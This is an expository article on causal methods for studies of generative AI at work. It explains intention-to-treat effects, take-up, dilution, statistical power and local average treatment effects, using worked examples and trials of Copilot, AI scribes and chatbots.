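# Access and Intensity of Use in Studies of Generative AI: Measuring How Much Individuals Use AI and What That Use Causes

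## Access, use and intensity: the distinctions the measurements rest on

Researchers who study generative AI at work want to know how it affects the people who use it, for instance whether programmers produce more code or office workers get through email faster. They usually compare people who have a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot with people who do not. But having a tool is different from using it, and people with the same software use it in very different amounts.

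Some studies of generative AI are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a tool. Others are natural experiments, in which an outside event decides it, such as the staggered release of a product. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) write that both kinds "consider an individual treated if they have access" and leave the intensity of use unobserved. In the later version, published in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) write that studies "typically" do this, and that they estimate the effect of an intention to treat, "not of genAI itself". The word "typically" makes the later version more accurate, because some trials do record use. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, for example, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in 66 large firms and logged who used the tool each week.

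### What a licence does and does not tell

Suppose a firm buys an AI assistant that sits inside its email, meeting and word-processing software, and gives Anna a licence. *Access* means that the tool is available to her and she may use it. She has access from the day the licence arrives, even if she never uses the tool. *Use*, in the barest sense, means that she has used it at least once. *Intensity of use* is how much she uses it, which a researcher might measure as a share of weeks, tasks or output. AI's part in her finished work is how much of that work, such as a report for her manager, came from the assistant.

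Anna and her colleague Ben get the same licence on the same morning, but Ben never opens the assistant. A list of licence holders shows no difference between them, even though they differ in both use and intensity of use. Intensity of use may also not match how much of a person's finished work the assistant writes. Suppose Anna asks for meeting summaries in nineteen weeks out of twenty but writes every word of her reports herself. Another colleague, Carla, opens the assistant in only two weeks, has it draft a long report each time, and sends the drafts on almost unchanged. Anna is much the heavier user when measured by weeks of use, but Carla is the heavier user when measured by share of finished text.

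Dillon and colleagues ran a full-scale experiment close to this example. The firms recruited 7,137 workers, and half of them, chosen at random, received a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they were free to ignore. Over roughly six months, 10% of the licence holders never used it and 1.6% used it every week. The median worker used it in 39% of weeks, and firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks.

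*Take-up* is the share of people with access who use the tool at all, and it depends on how use is defined. Take-up in this experiment was about 90%, counting anyone who used Copilot even once. For their headline estimate of the effect of using Copilot, Dillon and colleagues set the threshold at half the weeks. The median licence holder used it in 39% of weeks, so fewer than half meet that threshold. The weekly count is also coarse, because a week with one question and a week with fifty both count as one week of use.

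The natural unit of use is different in other jobs. For AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, the obvious unit is the visit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial of two scribes among 238 physicians at UCLA. About 15% of the physicians who had a scribe never used it, and physicians used the tools in only about 30 to 34% of visits.

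### Potential outcomes and random assignment

If the assistant saves Anna two hours of email a week, she spends eight hours on email when she uses it and would have spent ten in the same week, with the same inbox, without it. Statisticians call these two figures her *potential outcomes*, and the causal effect for her is the difference between them, eight minus ten, or −2 hours. Only one version of the week happens, so nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same individual (Imbens and Angrist 1994), and researchers have to compare different people.

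Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, spell out an assumption behind this way of talking, which is that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. This assumption can fail in offices. For example, if the assistant makes Anna's emails longer, Ben has more to read whether or not he has a licence.

Comparing different people works only if the groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. Random assignment makes them alike on average. When a lottery decides who gets a licence, heavy emailers and sceptics have the same chance of getting one, and so do people who differ in ways nobody has measured. A single draw can still produce unbalanced groups, but averaged over all possible draws, the difference in outcomes between the groups equals the true average effect of what the lottery assigned. Athey and Imbens derive this from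 the lottery alone, with no model of how workers behave.

The lottery covers the licence and stops there. Nobody draws lots for how often Anna opens the assistant. She decides that herself, for reasons that may have a good deal to do with her email. The evidence on what drives such choices is not reassuring for anyone who would like to treat them as random:

- **Employer.** Among the Copilot licence holders, knowing only which firm a person worked for accounts for 25.6% of the variation in use, against 11.8% for the person's own earlier work habits. A comparison of heavy and light users in that sample is partly a comparison of employers.
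- **Early experience.** Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, fitted a model of learning to six months of people's browsing records. In their simulations some users form a low opinion of ChatGPT, stop using it, and so never collect the experience that would correct them. The name they give this is the "belief trap". Light use can then be a result of a poor start as well as a cause of poor results later.
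- **The task at hand.** At Stanford, emergency physicians decided visit by visit whether to switch on a scribe, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. A physician who switched it on mainly for simple cases would make the scribe look fast even if it saved no time at all.

### Ten workers and a lottery

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Ten people work in an office, and five of them win a licence for an AI assistant in a lottery. The outcome is the number of hours each person spends on email per week. For simplicity, the assistant saves exactly two hours a week for anyone who uses it.

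The ten react to the lottery in different ways. A *complier* uses the assistant with a licence but not without one. A *never-taker* does not use it even with a licence. An *always-taker* uses it either way, through a private account if necessary. A fourth type is logically possible, the *defier*, who would use the assistant only when refused a licence. Researchers generally assume that there are no defiers, which Athey and Imbens find very plausible when the assignment is a random offer.

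| Type | Workers | Hours without the assistant | Hours with it | Hours if the worker wins a licence | Hours if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Never-taker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Always-taker | 2 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The never-takers get little email and see no point in the thing. The always-takers are drowning in email.

*Noncompliance* is any mismatch between assignment and behaviour. It includes the never-taker who is given a licence and doesn't use it, and the always-taker who loses the lottery and uses the assistant anyway. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats it as typical of "encouragement designs", experiments that nudge people towards a treatment but can't compel them to take it. Nearly every workplace trial of AI is an encouragement design, since a firm can hand out licences but can hardly make people rely on them.

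Say the draw comes out even, with three compliers, one never-taker and one always-taker on each side. The five licence holders average 8.4 hours of email and the other five average 9.6. The difference, minus 1.2 hours, is the *intention-to-treat (ITT) effect*: the average difference in outcome between people assigned access and people not assigned it, whatever they then did. In symbols, write Yᵢ(1) for worker i's hours after winning a licence and Yᵢ(0) for the hours after losing, each with whatever use the worker then chooses. The ITT effect among N workers is

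ITT = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Six workers contribute minus two hours each and four contribute nothing, so the average effect is minus 12 divided by 10, or minus 1.2 hours. This average saving is less than the two hours that use saves because four of the ten workers behave the same way whether they win or lose.

An as-treated analysis groups the same ten people by what they did. The five who use the assistant, namely the three compliers who won and both always-takers, average 10 hours of email a week, and the five who do not use it average 8. The assistant therefore appears to add two hours a week, when in fact it saves every user two hours. Another common alternative, the per-protocol analysis, excludes people who went against their assignment. Users then average 9.25 hours and non-users 8.75, so the difference is still in the wrong direction. Both analyses go wrong because the people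 who use the assistant regardless of the lottery had far more email to begin with.

In a group this small, the lottery's estimate depends heavily on who wins. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten. If both always-takers win and both never-takers lose, the ITT estimate is plus 2 hours. If the winners and losers are swapped, it is minus 4.4 hours. The average over all 252 draws is the true ITT effect, minus 1.2 hours, but a researcher gets only one draw. With thousands of workers, these chance imbalances mostly cancel out, but bias from people's choices does not shrink as the sample grows.

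Researchers also never see the first column of the table. As *Instrumental Variables* (2014) explains, the data show what each person did under the assignment they received, but not what they would have done under the other. A licence holder who uses the assistant could therefore be a complier or an always-taker. The share of each type is easier to estimate. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example in which 10% of the treatment group do not take the treatment and 10% of the control group do. If there are no defiers, the first 10% must be never-takers and the second always-takers. Because assignment was random, each share should be roughly the same in both groups, and the remaining 80% are compliers.

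### The clinical origin of intention to treat

Intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, comes from medicine, as does its name. *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received?* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) identifies an early example in a trial of whooping cough vaccine that Joseph Bell began in Virginia in 1936. Children in the vaccine group could refuse the injection, and children in the control group could get a vaccine elsewhere. Bell saw no way to limit the groups to children who had followed the plan "without destroying the randomness of the selection", so he compared the groups as he had drawn them.

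The statistician Peter Armitage set out the general case at a conference in Vienna in 1959. His example was a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. Surgeons will discover during operations that some patients are inoperable, but similar patients sent to radiotherapy are unlikely to be identified. Excluding the inoperable patients would therefore remove the sickest patients from the surgery group but not from the radiotherapy group. Armitage also had a practical reason for counting everyone. A doctor with a new patient can only choose to *attempt* surgery, so the outcomes of all patients assigned to surgery are the better guide to that choice. Two years later Austin Bradford Hill, who had chaired the conference, wrote in his textbook that readers might have to "measure the intention to treat in a given way".

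In the second part of their history, Chalmers and colleagues reproduce figures from a trial of coronary bypass surgery that David Newell reanalysed in 1992. The figures count deaths within two years and show how much the choice of analysis can matter.

| Patients grouped by | Deaths, drug treatment | Deaths, surgery | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment allotted (ITT) | 29 of 373 (7.8%) | 21 of 395 (5.3%) | 0.17 |
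| Treatment allotted, leaving out patients who did not receive it | 27 of 323 (8.4%) | 15 of 369 (4.1%) | 0.018 |
| Treatment received | 33 of 349 (9.5%) | 17 of 419 (4.1%) | 0.003 |

A p-value of 0.17 means that a gap this large would occur about one time in six even if the two treatments were equally good. When the same patients are grouped by the treatment they received, the evidence for surgery seems overwhelming. That evidence comes from the patients who didn't get the treatment they were allotted, whose numbers can be found by subtracting one row from another. Twenty-six patients allotted to surgery never had it, and six of them died, some presumably before a surgeon could operate. In the last row, those six deaths are counted under drug treatment. Fifty patients allotted to drugs had surgery instead, and only two of them died.

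Lewis and Machin (1993), in *Intention to treat*, cite guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Nordic Council on Medicines that had endorsed the principle by the end of the 1980s. The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch accepted it only where the trial's protocol specified in advance that the trial was studying the strategy of offering a treatment. Their reservation is fair and also applies to AI trials, because a firm deciding whether to buy licences is in the position of Armitage's doctor, but a worker deciding whether to open the assistant this afternoon is not.

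Besides keeping people in their original groups, researchers doing an intention-to-treat analysis must measure the outcome for everyone they randomised, according to the tutorial *Intention-to-treat analyses and missing outcome data*. A workplace trial that relies on a closing survey doesn't meet this requirement if the workers who gave up on the tool also skip the survey.

### From assignment to outcome

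Bell's vaccine was something a child either had or had not received. A worker with an AI assistant decides afresh every day, which puts an extra link in the chain:

assignment → take-up → intensity → outcome

When a study assigns access to an AI tool by lottery, chance determines who is offered access, but people choose whether to use the tool and how much. The outcome then depends on how much they use it and what they use it for, including how much of its output ends up in the finished work. The lottery justifies comparing the two assigned groups' outcomes and rates of use, but it does not by itself justify comparing people by whether or how much they used the tool.

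People in the control group may also use AI. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the Copilot experiment began, and Dillon and colleagues say that workers in both groups may have used it. Assignment can also affect the outcome through something other than use. Some firms in that experiment held introductory training sessions, and an hour spent thinking about how to handle email could change the habits of a licence holder who never opens Copilot.

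## What an estimate based on access measures

The ITT effect in the ten-person office was smaller than the two hours a week that the assistant saves each user. The same gap occurs in trials of any size, and a little algebra shows how large it is.

### The dilution formula

Write Dᵢ(1) = 1 if worker i would use the tool when given access, and 0 if not. Dᵢ(0) records in the same way what that worker would do without access. Let Bᵢ be the worker's outcome without the tool, and suppose that using it changes everybody's outcome by the same amount, τ. The two potential outcomes are then

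Yᵢ(1) = Bᵢ + τ × Dᵢ(1)

Yᵢ(0) = Bᵢ + τ × Dᵢ(0)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Bᵢ and leaves τ × [Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0)]. Averaged over all workers, Dᵢ(1) is the share who use the tool when they have access, p₁, and Dᵢ(0) is the share who use it anyway, p₀. The ITT effect is therefore

ITT = τ × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose that using a tool raises a worker's weekly output by 10 units, and that 30% of the people assigned access use it, as do 10% of the control group. Use adds 3 units to the average output of the group assigned access and 1 unit to that of the control group. The ITT effect is 10 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 2 units, a fifth of the effect on a person who uses the tool. In the office lottery, 80% of workers use the assistant if they win and 20% if they lose, so the ITT effect is −2 × (0.80 − 0.20) = −1.2 hours, as found earlier.

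The algebra holds only if Bᵢ is the same in both lines, meaning that access changes the outcome only through use. This assumption is called the *exclusion restriction*. One person's use must also not affect other people's outcomes.

Results from a hospital in China fit the formula closely. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines and readily recommended diagnostic tests. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives 27, which matches the reported fall in percentage points among patients who used the chatbot because they had access.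 The increase in testing scales the same way, from 2.7 points for access to 16 points for use.

They also tested whether the chatbot affected patients who did not have it. Before assigning patients, they randomly divided the physicians so that some saw no patients with access. Patients without access received similar care from both groups of physicians, which suggests that the physicians did not carry new habits from one patient to the next.

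### What a single average can conceal

If AI use has the same effect on everyone, the ITT estimate is too small, and anyone who knows p₁ and p₀ can correct it. If the effect varies from person to person, the estimate can mislead in ways unrelated to its size.

If nobody in the control group uses the tool, an ITT effect of 2 can come from 10% of people gaining 20 units each or from 80% gaining 2.5 units each. A manager would want to know which, because persuading more staff to use the tool might bring large gains in the first case, where most have never tried it, but would add little in the second, where most already use it.

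The same ambiguity arises when people use a tool for part of their work. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a UCLA trial of two AI scribes that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians with the scribe Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group, though they used it in only 29.5% of visits. If every visit took equally long to write up, and the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, the saving on each of those visits was about 32%. A scribe that saved 9.5% on every visit would have given the same overall figure. Physicians with the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used it slightly more often, in 33.5% of visits, but their writing time fell by only 1.7%, with a confidence interval from −9.4% to +5.9%. Low use alone therefore can't explain why DAX Copilot did worse, although the two scribes' confidence intervals overlap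 enough that chance might.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4. On average, access had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to lie in which advice they acted on, and a log of how often each owner used the assistant would not have recorded that.

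An ITT estimate can also leave out losses because the people who would lose from a tool choose not to use it. Suppose half of a workforce would gain 10 units from using a tool, the other half would lose 10, and everybody guesses correctly which half they are in. Only the first half use the tool, so the ITT effect is plus 5, but making everybody use it would have an average effect of zero. ITT estimates have a reputation for being cautious, but this one overstates the average effect of compulsory use.

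ITT effects can also mislead when compared between groups of people. Suppose junior and senior staff would both gain 10 units from using a tool, but 60% of juniors and 30% of seniors use it. The ITT effects are then 6 units for juniors and 3 for seniors. The effect is larger for juniors only because they are twice as likely to use the tool, but a reader could easily conclude that using it helps them twice as much.

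Researchers can check for this if they have measured use in each group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to a boss, and about half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Access raised the scores of people with less education by 1.242 standard deviations and those of people with more education by 0.834. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread; here it is that of the less educated participants who had no assistant.) Access raised AI use by 70 percentage points in the less educated group and 71 in the other, so take-up can't explain the larger gain. Intensity of use didn't differ much either, since users in both groups sent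 almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. The larger ITT effect in this experiment therefore seems to reflect a larger benefit.

### Use in the control group

The 70-point difference would have been wider if everybody in the control group had followed the rules. Cruces and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, and anyone who left the web page saw a reminder. Even so, 31% of the control group left the page during the task. To find out who had gone to a chatbot, the researchers saved a copy of each answer every minute and looked for two kinds of trace:

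- Direct evidence, such as emojis, bullet-point formatting or a stray piece of a conversation with an AI, turned up for 6% of the control group.
- A sudden jump in word count, as large as those of treated participants who used the assistant, turned up for another 7%.

That makes about 13% in all, with 11% among the less educated and 15% among the more educated. This is an estimate of suspected use, and it could be too high or too low. It would include a participant who wrote a draft in a word processor and pasted it in, and miss one who consulted a chatbot on a phone without leaving the page.

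Take-up in the treated group was 84% overall, 81% among the less educated and 86% among the more educated. If suspected users in the control group gained as much as users in the treated group, then by the dilution formula the ITT effect against a control group with no AI would have been about 16% larger for the less educated (81 divided by 70) and 21% larger for the more educated (86 divided by 71). The researchers are therefore right to call their estimates conservative, but the understatement is modest.

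Supervision can keep control-group use close to zero for an hour. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, brought 211 undergraduates into computer rooms at Middlebury College in spring 2025 to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with and without permission to use AI sat in separate rooms, each watched by two proctors. Although more than 80% of students at the college already used AI, almost nobody in the control group broke the ban. No employer could supervise an office this closely for six months, and some people will refuse to take part in a study if they have to work without AI.

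*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, says that control groups in online studies are likely to use AI because the tools are freely available. It recommends activity logs or screen recordings, and a definition of compliance such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. For the dilution formula, the definition must also cover substitutes for the assigned tool. In the hospital trial, the 17% figure covers only use of the hospital's own chatbot. If some of those patients would otherwise have asked a public chatbot the same questions, the difference in use of any chatbot was less than 17 points, and the effect of consulting a chatbot rather than none was larger than the 27 points reported.

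Whether AI use in the control group is a flaw depends on the comparison of interest. A scientist who wants to know what AI does to people's work needs a control group that doesn't use it. A firm deciding whether to buy licences doesn't need one, because its staff will use free tools if it doesn't buy any, and the benefit of buying is what the licences add to that use.

### The cost in sample size

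Low take-up also makes an effect harder to detect. The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and it depends on the size of the effect relative to the random variation in the estimate. That variation shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The sample a trial needs is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the difference in take-up between its groups, as the economist David McKenzie states in the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*.

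| Difference in take-up | Sample needed, relative to full compliance |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 |
| 75 points | 1.8 times |
| 50 points | 4 times |
| 30 points | 11 times |
| 20 points | 25 times |
| 10 points | 100 times |

If 30% of the treatment group use the tool and nobody in the control group does, a trial needs about eleven times as many people (1 ÷ 0.30²) as it would if everybody complied. If 10% of the control group use it as well, the difference in use between the groups drops to 20 percentage points, and the trial needs 25 times as many people as with full compliance (1 ÷ 0.20²), more than double the number needed without control-group use.

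In McKenzie's example, a training course raises firms' profits by 10% from an average of $1,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000. To have a 90% chance of detecting that increase, a researcher needs 2,102 firms in each group if every invited firm attends and 8,406 if half attend. The same calculation gives about 23,400 if 30% attend.

The rule assumes that the people who take up a programme benefit no more from it than the others would. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, McKenzie works out what happens when effects vary and nobody in the control group takes part. The expected ITT effect then has two parts. One is take-up multiplied by the average effect of the programme across everybody, as in the dilution formula. The other depends on how much the effect varies and on how strongly it is correlated with taking part. In symbols, with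 take-up p, average effect μ, standard deviation of the effects σ, and correlation ρ,

expected ITT = pμ + ρσ√(p(1 − p))

If people who stand to gain more are likelier to take part, ρ is positive and the second part offsets some of the dilution. In one set of calculations, McKenzie finds that power falls from 99.7% at full take-up to 64.7% at half take-up when ρ is zero, but only to 90.4% when people sort themselves perfectly by benefit. Power can even rise slightly as take-up falls from 100% if the first people to drop out are those the programme would have harmed. At 5% take-up, however, power is very low whatever the correlation. McKenzie still advises researchers to plan with the simple rule. That seems sensible for AI tools, since few workers can know how much a tool will help them before they have used it.

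### Three trials of GitHub Copilot

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised trials in which companies offered software developers GitHub Copilot, a different product from the Microsoft 365 Copilot in the office experiment described earlier. The developers' version suggested code as they typed. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, so their results apply to the autocompletion of that period, not to the coding agents that came later.

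The companies ran the trials for their own purposes and in different ways. The table gives effects on weekly *pull requests*, pieces of finished code that a developer submits for review. Effects are percentages of the average before the trial, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Trial period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
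| How the company offered Copilot | Email | Email, training, encouragement from managers | Invitations in random order |
| Effect of use, main estimate | 27.4 (12.9) | 17.9 (18.7) | 54.0 (42.6) |
| ITT effect before controls had access | 3.9 (3.8) | 9.4 (9.7) | Not reported |
| Effect of use in those same weeks | 22.2 (22.0) | 18.7 (19.0) | Not reported |

Microsoft sent its invitations almost three months before the release of ChatGPT. Two weeks later, 8.5% of the invited developers had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% by the middle of March. By then coding assistants were becoming well known, and developers in the control group were asking for one. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, and gave them access. By January 2024, 64.0% of the former control group had adopted Copilot, compared with 75.6% of the group invited first.

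These figures show roughly how much an ITT effect can change when only take-up changes. Suppose that using Copilot raised output by 26% throughout. The difference in take-up between the groups was about 8 percentage points after two weeks, 42 points in March 2023 and 12 points the following January, so the ITT effect would have been about 2%, then 11%, then 3%. The difference grew because of two emails and shrank because the restriction on the control group ended.

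Combining the three trials, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26.08% among developers who used it. They count anyone who ever used Copilot as a user, including people who later stopped. They calculate the figure from the effect of being offered Copilot, using the offer as an instrumental variable for use. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since appeared in *Management Science*, and its abstract describes each experiment as noisy and the results as varying between them.

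Cui and colleagues report the effects of access in their appendix. For Microsoft and Accenture, they cut off the data just before the control groups began to adopt Copilot in large numbers. Over that period, assignment to Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 4.66% across the two companies, with a standard error of 3.56, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. The same data give an estimated effect of use of 20.16%, with a standard error of 14.37. Converting the effect of access into an effect of use increases both the estimate and its uncertainty without adding evidence.

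The Microsoft column of the table also shows why the final take-up rate is the wrong number to put into the formula. Adoption reached 44.2% by the end of the 29 weeks that the appendix covers, but the ratio of the ITT effect to the effect of use, 3.9 to 22.2, implies an average difference in use of only about 18 points. Most adopters signed up late and counted as non-users for most of the period. By McKenzie's rule, an 18-point difference multiplies the required sample by about 30. Pull requests are also erratic, and developers made none in 63% of the weekly records at Microsoft. With such data, even a trial of well over a thousand people can be too small to give a precise estimate.

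For their main estimate, Cui and colleagues recovered some precision by keeping the later weeks and giving more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in use. This reduced the standard error for Microsoft from 22.0 to 12.9. However, the estimate then reflects some periods, such as March 2023, more than others, which matters if Copilot was improving at the time.

The combined estimate includes 4,867 developers, fewer than the table's total, because the researchers excluded some people. Most of the exclusions are routine, but at the manufacturer they dropped 24 developers who had used Copilot before their turn to get access. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them, though excluding 24 people out of 3,054 can hardly have changed the result.

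The combined estimate of 26% excludes a fourth trial, an earlier Accenture experiment that the company abandoned in April 2023 after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. There is no record of the control group's Copilot use before October. Assuming the control group did not use it before then, the estimated effect of use is −39%, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%. A researcher needs such an assumption to estimate the effect of use when records are missing, but can calculate an ITT effect without any record of use.

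Comparing subgroups is also a problem in the Copilot trials. In the appendix, Cui and colleagues find larger ITT effects for recent hires, junior staff and developers who had produced less before the trial. They caution that these differences could come from take-up, benefit or both. Take-up did differ by tenure at Microsoft, where 81.6% of developers with shorter tenure had adopted Copilot by the end of the data, compared with 72.1% of those with longer tenure.

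### When the effect of access is the right answer

Although an intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate is diluted, it requires fewer assumptions than any estimate of the effect of use. In particular, it does not require the assumption that access affects outcomes only through use.

That advantage matters because access tends to come with other things. In the Middlebury experiment, students allowed to use AI had ChatGPT, Wikipedia and the college library open in the browser, while the control group had Google in place of ChatGPT. Part of any difference in learning could therefore come from only the control group having a search engine open. In the Argentine experiment, people with access also received a short tutorial. In both cases, an ITT estimate validly measures the combined effect of all the differences between the groups. Estimating the effect of AI use also requires assuming that the other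 differences had no effect.

Contractor and Reyes argue that the ITT effect, here the effect of permitting AI, may be the number a college needs, because a college can choose whether to permit AI but can't force students to use it. Permission, with a logged-in account running GPT-4o, raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points. It also raised scores on a test taken immediately afterwards, without AI, by 7.2 points from a control-group average of 56.3%. For students whose use depended on permission, the estimated effect of use was 10.4 points, close to the 10.9 that the dilution formula gives. A week later, the ITT effect was 3.9 points, with weaker evidence (p = 0.068).

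The ITT estimate of 7.2 is the relevant figure for a college considering a change of rules, because about three in ten students will not use AI even when they have access to it. The college also needs to know what produced the gain, which the estimate does not show. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the test that followed, by 5.6 percentage points according to proctors and 9.6 according to the students themselves. Contractor and Reyes calculate that rule-breaking could account for 17 to 22% of the gain in scores. The estimate still correctly measures the effect of access on scores, but not all of that effect is learning.

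Employers are in much the same position as the college. Cui and colleagues write that the ITT effect may reflect what a manager could expect from offering Copilot without requiring anyone to use it. They add that managers should not rely on adoption rates from early in the trials, because adoption rose a great deal afterwards. In their view, the effect of use may be the better guide to what a company will eventually gain. A firm that pays for every licence, used or not, should compare the price of a licence with the ITT effect, while a firm that pays only for use should compare the price with the effect of use.

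*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes ITT the primary analysis and uses the effect among compliers as a check on it. This is a good default as long as researchers report take-up in both groups alongside the result. An ITT effect depends on what was offered, how and when. Without both take-up rates, another employer can't judge whether the effect would carry over to an office where take-up would be higher or where everybody already has a chatbot.

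The default suits safety testing less well. Some trials measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, such as work with biological agents, and their researchers may want to know what a determined and skilful user could achieve. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, draws on interviews with practitioners, many of whom had found that participants given AI used it less than researchers expected. A small ITT effect in such a trial could mean that the AI offers little help or that participants barely used it. Most practitioners interviewed thought that participants in tests of maximum capability should be trained in AI tools or already know them.

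## From the effect of access to the effect of use

Rearranging the dilution formula gives the effect of use as the ITT effect divided by the difference in use between the groups. This calculation relies on assumptions that can fail in AI trials in ways that are easy to miss.

### Dividing by the difference in use

Researchers who evaluated social programmes had to convert the effect of access into the effect of use long before generative AI, because many people assigned to a programme never took part. In *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, Bloom (1984) presented ways to estimate a programme's effect despite these no-shows. In *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998) explained the reasoning behind the standard method, which they trace to 1980.

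Suppose a large firm gives licences for an AI assistant to half its staff by lottery. Thirty percent of the winners use the assistant, and nobody can use it without a licence. The table shows the average number of hours staff spend on email each week.

| | Would use the assistant if licensed (30%) | Would not use it (70%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a licence | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Did not win | 11 (inferred) | 9 (assumed) | 9.6 |

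The firm can observe everything in the top row. Among the losers it sees only the overall average, 9.6 hours, because it cannot tell who would have used a licence. Since a lottery formed the groups, about 30% of the losers must also be would-be users. The firm assumes that a licence does not change how long people who ignore the assistant spend on email, so the other 70% of losers average 9 hours. The would-be users must then average 11 hours, because 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.6. Using the assistant therefore cuts their time on email from 11 hours to 9.

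The shortcut gives the same answer. The ITT effect is 9.0 − 9.6 = −0.6 hours, and −0.6 ÷ 0.3 = −2.

If some people in the control group also use the tool, the divisor is the difference between the two rates of use:

effect of use = ITT effect ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

In the ten-person office described earlier, that is −1.2 ÷ 0.6 = −2 hours.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) showed in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that when the effect differs from person to person, this ratio is the average effect of use among compliers, which they named the *local average treatment effect (LATE)*. The lottery changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so the whole difference between the groups comes from the compliers, who make up p₁ − p₀ of the workforce. Dividing the difference by that share gives the compliers' average effect.

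Economists call the lottery in this calculation an *instrument*, meaning that it changes use and affects the outcome only through use. The difference in use that it produces, p₁ − p₀, is the *first stage*.

### Four assumptions and how they fail

**Independence** means that the instrument is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. A lottery ensures this, but many studies of AI have no lottery. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied a tool on the job platform Freelancer.com that writes a cover letter for a job advertisement in one click. Only members on a plan costing at least $8.95 a month had access. That plan allowed 100 applications a month, compared with six for free members, and people who pay to apply for 100 jobs probably differ from people who don't.

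The researchers therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much each group's letters changed after the tool arrived in April 2023. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and anyone could buy access to it. If paying members adopted it sooner, the estimated effect of the platform's tool would include some of GPT-4's effect. The researchers assume, and offer evidence, that GPT-4's effect had settled by the time the tool arrived. They estimate that access increased how closely letters matched the advertisements by 0.16 standard deviations, and that use increased it by 1.31. The division made the estimate about eight times as large, and it would enlarge any bias by the same factor.

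**Relevance** means that the instrument changes use. It fails if a firm gives chatbot licences to people who already have an equally good free chatbot. Suppose that licences raise chatbot use by only two percentage points, and that licence holders, by chance, spend 0.1 hours less on email than the others. Dividing 0.1 by 0.02 then gives a false five-hour effect of use. Relevance is the easiest of the four assumptions to check, because a researcher with records of use in both groups can compare them.

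The dilution formula assumes **exclusion**, meaning that access affects the outcome only through use. Random assignment does not guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist point out. Suppose the firm in the table above trains every licence holder in handling email, and the training alone saves each of them 0.3 hours a week. The ITT effect grows from −0.6 to −0.9 hours. Dividing by 0.3, the share of licence holders who use the assistant, then gives an apparent effect of −3 hours instead of −2, because the calculation attributes everyone's savings from the training to the assistant's effect on that 30%.

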